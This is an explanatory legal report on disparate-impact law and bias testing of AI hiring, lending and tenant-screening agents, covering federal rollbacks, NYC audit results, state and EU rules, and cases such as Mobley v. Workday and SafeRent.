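The opinion describes Congress as having acquiesced in disparate impact liability. Burrows replies that overwhelming majorities in both houses reaffirmed it in 1991. The text they passed is hard to reconcile with a defence that employers can easily meet. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court had asked whether a practice served the employer's goals "in a significant way". Congress rejected that standard as too generous to employers and restored the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. A practice that is merely convenient would not clearly satisfy even the standard Congress rejected.

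The 1991 Act's limits on damages also suggest that a successful impact claim is not a finding of probable intent. If it were, it would be odd to deny the applicant the damages that the Act allows for intentional discrimination.

These points show what Congress probably meant, but Congress cannot make an unconstitutional rule valid by passing it. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on the principle of avoiding a reading that raises serious constitutional doubts if the text reasonably allows another. The statutory reply therefore succeeds only if "business necessity" can't reasonably mean "helpful to the business", or if the ordinary reading raises no serious constitutional doubt.

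Both sides claim support from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in White suburbs. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it added safeguards. Plaintiffs must connect a disparity to a specific policy, defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interest their policy serves, and courts should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". The Court warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

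The Office of Legal Counsel bases its corrections largely on these safeguards, which can defeat a claim. When the case returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy. But the Supreme Court did not limit claims to probable intentional discrimination. It said that disparate-impact liability can also counteract unconscious prejudice, and that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate an effort to solve a problem by race-neutral means. *Inclusive Communities* therefore supports requiring strict proof of causation much more than it supports treating disparate impact only as a way to find intentional discrimination.

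*Callais* gives the opinion better support, because it shows the current Court narrowing a law about results in this way. Burrows answers that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, while Title VII's employment rules are race-neutral. The difference matters for remedies, because a state has to sort voters by race to create a majority-Black district, whereas an employer can drop a deduction for career breaks without classifying anyone by race. The distinction is persuasive for that kind of remedy, but much less so when an employer trains its model to minimise the racial gap.

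### Whether measuring a gap is discrimination

A tester calculates selection rates after the agent has made its decisions, so the calculation changes none of them. It describes groups and does not classify any applicant for treatment. Hellman's distinction between collecting racial information and using it rests on the same idea. Burrows adds that the law forbids only unjustified gaps, so an employer that finds a gap can still keep a requirement that the job needs.

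Lucas is concerned about what employers do with the figures. She argued in her NPR interview that after 2020 some companies published workforce data and then began to hire and promote by race or sex, with some paying managers bonuses for meeting diversity targets. Such conduct may well be unlawful, but an employer can measure a gap without doing any of it. According to the opinion, a related problem is that the guidelines lead employers to consider race when they evaluate almost every practice. The guidelines require validation only where there is an adverse impact, and an employer often can't know whether there is one until it has compared the groups.

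However, the opinion does not condemn measurement. It accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, including a company-wide pattern of it, and someone has to compile those statistics. Under the opinion's reasoning, an employer may therefore compare its agent's selection rates for different groups, but the legal risk lies in how it responds to the result.

The opinion also does not bind the courts. It guides federal agencies, but private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, according to the National Law Review. Lower courts must still follow *Griggs* unless the Supreme Court overrules or narrows it. An employer that stopped testing because of the opinion would be counting on the Court to do so.

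### The Colorado case

Before the Justice Department advised the EEOC, it made the same constitutional argument against a Colorado law on AI. The law, SB24-205, passed in 2024 and covered AI systems used for decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. It required companies that developed or used those systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, a term that included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The companies also had disclosure and reporting duties. The state later postponed the law's start to June 2026.

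On 9 April 2026, xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, sued to challenge Colorado's law. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it had moved to intervene on the company's side. The department argued that Colorado violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The objection to the prevention duty depends on the same claim about pressure as the later opinion. The law required reasonable care, not equal selection rates, which weakens the objection. A company could have complied by testing its system and removing a factor that did not help predict job performance. But the law set no numerical limit for an acceptable gap, so a cautious company might have aimed for equal rates to be safe.

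The objection to the exemption is different because it concerns what the state itself wrote rather than a prediction about how companies would react. The Justice Department called the exemption a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms, but it covered only the use of a system for the sole purpose of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. An agent that sent extra invitations to women would probably have qualified, while one that added points to women's scores would not, because scoring doesn't expand the pool. Employers also remained subject to Title VII regardless of Colorado's exemption.

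Still, the state was favouring one reason for considering race over others, and a court applying strict scrutiny might have struck down the exemption while keeping the rest of the law. The same provision also exempted systems that a company used solely to test itself for discrimination. This second exemption is much easier to defend because it protects measurement and gives no applicant an advantage.

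Colorado has since repealed and replaced the 2024 law. Courts normally don't need to rule on a law that has been repealed, so any ruling on the theory behind the Justice Department's intervention will probably have to come from another case.

### How the federal government is withdrawing

Federal agencies can reduce the use of disparate impact without waiting for the courts, because they decide which cases to bring and which regulations to keep. In April 2025, President Trump told them in Executive Order 14281 to give such enforcement low priority. By the Justice Department's summary, the order rejected disparate impact liability insofar as it creates an almost insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Some employers fear such a presumption, but the description fits the three-step test that courts apply less well, because that test lets the employer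 defend the challenged practice.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact provisions from its Title VI regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Private individuals have been unable to sue under such provisions since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so enforcement depended on the agency that supplied the money. For the police forces, courts and other bodies that the department funds, the change removes the main use that an unexplained gap between groups had under Title VI. A paired test would still be relevant if it helped to prove intentional discrimination.

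The EEOC made several changes in 2026. In July it withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, according to the National Law Review. Those guidelines had encouraged employers to analyse their own practices for adverse impact and allowed them to respond with goals and timetables based on race or sex. The Office of Legal Counsel had objected that this combination let an employer go from measuring a gap to using racial preferences without any finding that it had broken the law. The EEOC has also voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which matters for agents that read background checks.

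On 8 December 2026, the EEOC's commissioners decided by two votes to one to withdraw the 1978 guidelines' standards for selection procedures, among them the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. NPR's account of that day's meeting covers only the vote on demographic reports. In its published plans, the EEOC had projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027 and said it would not affect how the other agencies that jointly adopted the guidelines apply them. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has separately removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

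Without the four-fifths rule, statistical significance is likely to matter more. The guideline of two or three standard deviations comes from the Supreme Court, so the EEOC cannot rescind it. Relying on significance would help the employer in the running example, whose gap fails the four-fifths rule but could easily be due to chance. It would not help a very large employer with a small but statistically significant gap.

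The guidelines also helped employers by giving them an accepted method for proving business necessity, the National Law Review points out. Title VII still requires that proof if an applicant shows a disparate impact, but employers will have less official guidance on how to provide it. Courts may continue to treat the old validation methods as persuasive. The same article advises employers to keep their records and run their analyses through lawyers, so that legal privilege protects the results. This makes sense for each employer, but if many do it, fewer test results will reach applicants or researchers.

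### The end of the demographic reports

The EEOC's vote to end its demographic reports bears most directly on measurement. Olson and Savage (2026) explain in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the reporting rule dates from 1966 and covers companies with at least 100 employees and federal contractors with at least 50. In July, the EEOC (2026) formally proposed ending these reports and similar ones from other kinds of employer. It had earlier estimated that the reports took 5.2 million hours a year and cost employers about $273 million.

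The reports count employees by job category, not applicants, so they couldn't be used to calculate an agent's selection rates, but they helped investigators decide where to look. Karla Gilbride, formerly the EEOC's general counsel, told NPR that investigations would become slower and more laborious without them. Lucas answers that the agency can still subpoena the data it needs. A subpoena works once the agency suspects a particular employer, but it is a poor substitute for the reports in identifying which employers to suspect.

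The 1978 guidelines also require employers to keep records that allow an analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC planned to remove this requirement through a separate process that includes public comment. This proposal is less prominent but could matter more for testing agents. If employers stopped recording applicants' groups, testers could still run paired tests, because they invent the signals of group membership used in those tests. But to compare the selection rates of real applicants, they would have to guess each applicant's group from names and addresses, and some guesses would be wrong.

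### Credit and housing

Regulators have moved in the same direction on lending and housing. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed withdrawing its disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act.

The effect of removing a regulation depends on where the right to sue comes from:

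| Law | Main basis for impact claims | Can private people sue over impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | The 1991 Act | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Supreme Court ruling of 2005 | Employees can; courts disagree about applicants |
| Fair Housing Act | *Inclusive Communities* | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Federal regulation and lower-court rulings | Disputed |
| Title VI | Agency regulations | No, since 2001 |

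Disparate-impact claims in housing are fairly secure, because the Supreme Court based them on the Fair Housing Act. A tenant whom a screening agent rejects could still rely on a gap in selection rates if she can connect it to a specific policy. Credit claims are less secure, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. A mortgage applicant may be able to use the Fair Housing Act instead, because it also covers home loans. Someone who applies for a credit card or a car loan has no such alternative, so in those cases a paired test that shows direct use of a protected trait may soon be much more useful in court than a comparison of approval rates.

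## Who must test, and what audits and lawsuits have found

Title VII forbids discrimination in hiring, but it doesn't order anyone to test a hiring agent. Duties and incentives to test come from a city, a few states and the European Union. They differ in what somebody has to measure, who measures it, and what follows from a bad result:

| Rules | What to measure | Who measures it | After a bad result |
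|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race, every year | Independent auditor | The employer publishes it |
| California employment rules | Nothing specific, but testing counts as evidence | Employer or vendor, if they choose | Courts can consider the result and the response to it |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Nothing | Nobody in particular | The employer is liable if the AI has a discriminatory effect |
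| EU AI Act | Bias in training, validation and test data | Company that develops the system | The developer must prevent or reduce the bias |

Only New York's law has produced several years of published results.

### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. It applies only when the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

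The law covers the agent in the running example because it books interviews from its own scores. The same agent would not be covered if a recruiter read every application and gave her own view as much weight as the agent's score. Outsiders can't easily check whether an employer's recruiters do this.

The law applies to jobs based at a New York City office at least part of the time, and to remote jobs associated with one. The audit leaves out age and disability, so an agent that rejected everyone over 60 could get a perfect result.

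An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. For tools that only produce scores, the auditor calculates the median-based impact ratio described earlier. The employer then publishes a summary with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it uses the tool.

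The law sets no passing score and, according to the city's guidance, doesn't require any action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.50 has complied, but withholding the results is a violation even if the ratio is 1.00. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Only the employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit, so the vendor pays no fine.

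*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What employers published

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

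The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. They mainly sampled companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the study offers little evidence about employers of low-paid workers.

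Employers may also be publishing audits selectively. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.80. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then withheld it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines for one violation a day come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. An employer with a bad result might therefore accept the fine rather than publish the audit.

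Low ratios were more common in *Auditing the Audits*, a larger study of all 116 audits that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) could find up to November 2024. In 53% of those audits, at least one ratio was below 0.80. Part of the difference from the earlier finding arises because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 ratios independently had the 2.3% chance of being low that the first study implies, about 38% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone.

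Missing data makes many of the better results unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues checked how much this could matter with the same extreme assumption as in the city's résumé illustration, that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

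In the running example, the agent might also have assessed 60 people of unknown sex. If all 60 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 7.8% (36 of 460) if none of them were selected, or as high as 20.9% (96 of 460) if all of them were. With the men's rate held at 12%, the impact ratio could range from 0.65 to 1.74. In the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80 under the same kind of assumption. The share fell to 28% when the unknown applicants were assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

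Some audits provided almost no information about the tool. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of real applicants, and in at least one of these, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores would show no systematic gap even if the tool discriminated. Several employers also published what appeared to be the same results, probably because the law lets them pool data. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

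The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP, the enforcing agency, had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Enforcement relies on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. DCWP has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

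These failures suggest that employers shouldn't decide for themselves whether a duty to audit applies to them, but they don't show that the duty is useless. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits in a standard format, which would at least stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

### Two states that regulate the outcome

California and Illinois make employers responsible for the effects of automated decisions but don't require an audit. Employers therefore have a reason to test, and they can choose the method.

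California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated decision systems that took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's employment discrimination law to any computational process that makes a hiring decision or helps a person make one, so coverage does not depend, as it does in New York, on how much weight the employer gives a score. The rules also cover every characteristic the law protects, including age and disability.

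Under California's rules, a court can consider an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as evidence for a claim or a defence. The quality, scope and recency of the testing are also relevant, as are its results and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap caused by career breaks would therefore help its defence by removing the deduction, but the finding would be evidence against it if it did nothing. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years, so a tester may be able to reconstruct a decision long after the agent made it.

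An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion or similar decisions if doing so discriminates on a protected ground, even unintentionally. They must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI in these decisions. The Act also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected class. A tester could check an agent for this by changing only the postcode on each application, although the result would be hard to interpret if the job required living nearby.

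Like Colorado's repealed law, neither state's rules set a numerical limit for an acceptable gap.

### The EU's duty to examine the data

The EU's AI Act classifies AI used to recruit workers, assess people's creditworthiness or prioritise emergency patients as high-risk. It puts most of the duties on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a provider trains a model on past performance ratings, that examination should include checking whether supervisors rated women fairly.

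Examining an agent's training data can give a different answer from testing its decisions. The experiment with admissions scores showed that a model can copy a bias even when its inputs leave out gender. A language model may also behave differently after post-training, and a vendor that builds a hiring agent on another company's model may never see the pretraining text. The provider's separate duties on risk management and accuracy therefore matter because they require it to test the finished system.

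A provider may need data on people's race, religion or health to look for bias, but EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process such data. Article 10 makes an exception if the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to others, and delete it once the bias is corrected. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so a provider can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

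The exception covers providers but not the employers that use their systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to those employers, as part of a package that also delays the Act. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Deman argues that the Act also leaves a gap for bias that emerges only once a system is in use. An agent that keeps notes from one applicant to the next could develop this kind of bias.

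### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in 2023. He alleged that companies using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

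Workday replied that it was not the employer. But Title VII's definition of an employer includes the employer's agent, which here means a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf, not an AI agent. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday part of their traditional role of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

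Only disparate impact claims went forward. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed other people to join the age discrimination claim. In March 2026, she confirmed that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. Courts disagree on this question, as mentioned earlier, and she later refused to let Workday appeal it immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

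Judge Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She allowed claims under California's employment law even from people who lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from California. Under that law, the company is directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, so the applicants don't have to prove that each of Workday's customers broke the law.

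She also allowed a claim that the software used proxies for disability. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that such tools can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. A tester would have to check for this the way the running example checks for career breaks, not with a name test.

The judge rejected two additions because the applicants had made them without permission. One was a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable because it used the same tools to hire its own staff.

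These rulings decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not that the software discriminates. Sellers reports from court filings that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period, but that figure doesn't show how many an AI feature had scored.

The next dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse a class action and to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age-discrimination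 group.

The pooling problem described earlier also arises in law. Combined selection rates could mislead if each customer uses different settings, but they are the best evidence if one scoring model treats older applicants the same way everywhere. Comparing age groups within each employer and job would help distinguish these two situations, but it requires access to the data.

### The SafeRent settlement

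A tenant-screening case had a more definite result. In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, tried to rent an apartment with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. The landlord turned her down because of a low score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She and others sued, alleging that the score relied heavily on credit history and ignored the voucher, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

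The complaint is about the choice of inputs. Vouchers cover on average about 73% of the rent, so the tenant would pay about $405 a month for a $1,500 apartment. A score calculated as if she owed the full $1,500 will probably overstate the risk that the landlord won't be paid. A test that checked only whether the score used race would have missed this problem, as it would have with the health tool that predicted costs.

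SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 the court allowed the main disparate impact claims to go ahead. The company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed that for five years it would not use its score to give landlords accept-or-decline recommendations on applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score for those applicants.

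The settlement is not a precedent, and no court decided whether the score had an unlawful impact. But the validation requirement is more demanding than New York's audit, because a score that isn't shown to work for the people it is used on must stay off the market.

### What outsiders can test

Rejected applicants and researchers rarely see an agent's instructions, its scores or the other applications. Goodman, drawing again on Ajunwa, notes that trade secret law also protects hiring systems from outside scrutiny.

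Applicants can run a paired test through the ordinary application form. One applicant did this with iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors. After a rejection, she applied again with the same details but a later date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The EEOC sued, alleging that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company paid $365,000 to settle in 2023.

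Two applications were enough because a fixed age limit produces the same result every time. Discrimination by a language model is harder to detect because its decisions can vary between runs. If an agent interviews the same applicant in 30% of runs under one name and 40% under another, an outsider would need about 350 applications under each name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer would notice 700 near-identical applications. Researchers can write more varied applications and assign the names at random, or spread the applications across many employers that use the same product. The second approach measures the product's average effect, combined with the effects of each employer's settings and recruiters' decisions.

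Tests that use false profiles usually break a website's terms of use. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to test hiring websites this way would not commit a crime under the main federal computer fraud law merely by violating those terms. The websites could still close their accounts or sue for breach of contract.

Outsiders can't calculate selection rates for real applicants without the records, and even a lawsuit may not produce them. In the Workday case, a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make the company hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of the customers had told the applicants to get it from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The judge encouraged the parties to resolve the problem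 together.

The EU's AI Act will give some people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system. The explanation could help an applicant spot an irrelevant reason, but it doesn't show how the system treated other applicants.

### When a company's own audit becomes evidence

A rejected applicant can use a published audit against the employer that posted it. An impact ratio of 0.60 on the employer's website gives the applicant a factual basis for a disparate impact claim before any court orders the employer to disclose its records. The employer can reply that the figure combines data from several companies or jobs, but such pooling also makes a ratio of 0.95 a weak defence.

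Companies can often keep unpublished tests secret. In the same May 2026 order, the magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. According to Maatman and colleagues, the privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. A company would have a much weaker claim to secrecy for tests that engineers run routinely to improve a product.

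The applicants objected that Workday had publicised its testing in a fact sheet. The judge held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed. Workday can therefore tell the public that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", in the words Sellers quotes, without showing the applicants the results. Such a statement is very weak evidence that the tools do not discriminate.

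The judge did order Workday to produce the demographic reports it had filed with the government on its own workforce. Workday uses its own tools to hire, so the reports could help show whether it knew about possible disparities. The EEOC has since voted to end its part of this reporting.

A company that wants to use its tests as a defence generally has to disclose them, because courts don't let a party rely on favourable privileged results while hiding the rest. Keeping every test secret is also risky under California's rules, because the company may appear to have done none. A company can instead test privately with lawyers, fix the problems they find, and then run a second test for disclosure. This is reasonable if the fixes are real. But a company could also run 20 private tests and disclose a repeat of the most favourable one, so a court should ask how the company chose the test it presents.

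Lending law protects voluntary testing better than federal employment law does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's voluntary self-test is privileged if the lender takes appropriate corrective action whenever the test shows that a violation probably occurred. The privilege covers tests that create new information, such as paired applications, but not an analysis of existing loan files. A lender loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence. Federal employment law has no equivalent, so an employer that tests its hiring agent, finds a gap and closes it has no similar assurance that the result will stay out of court.
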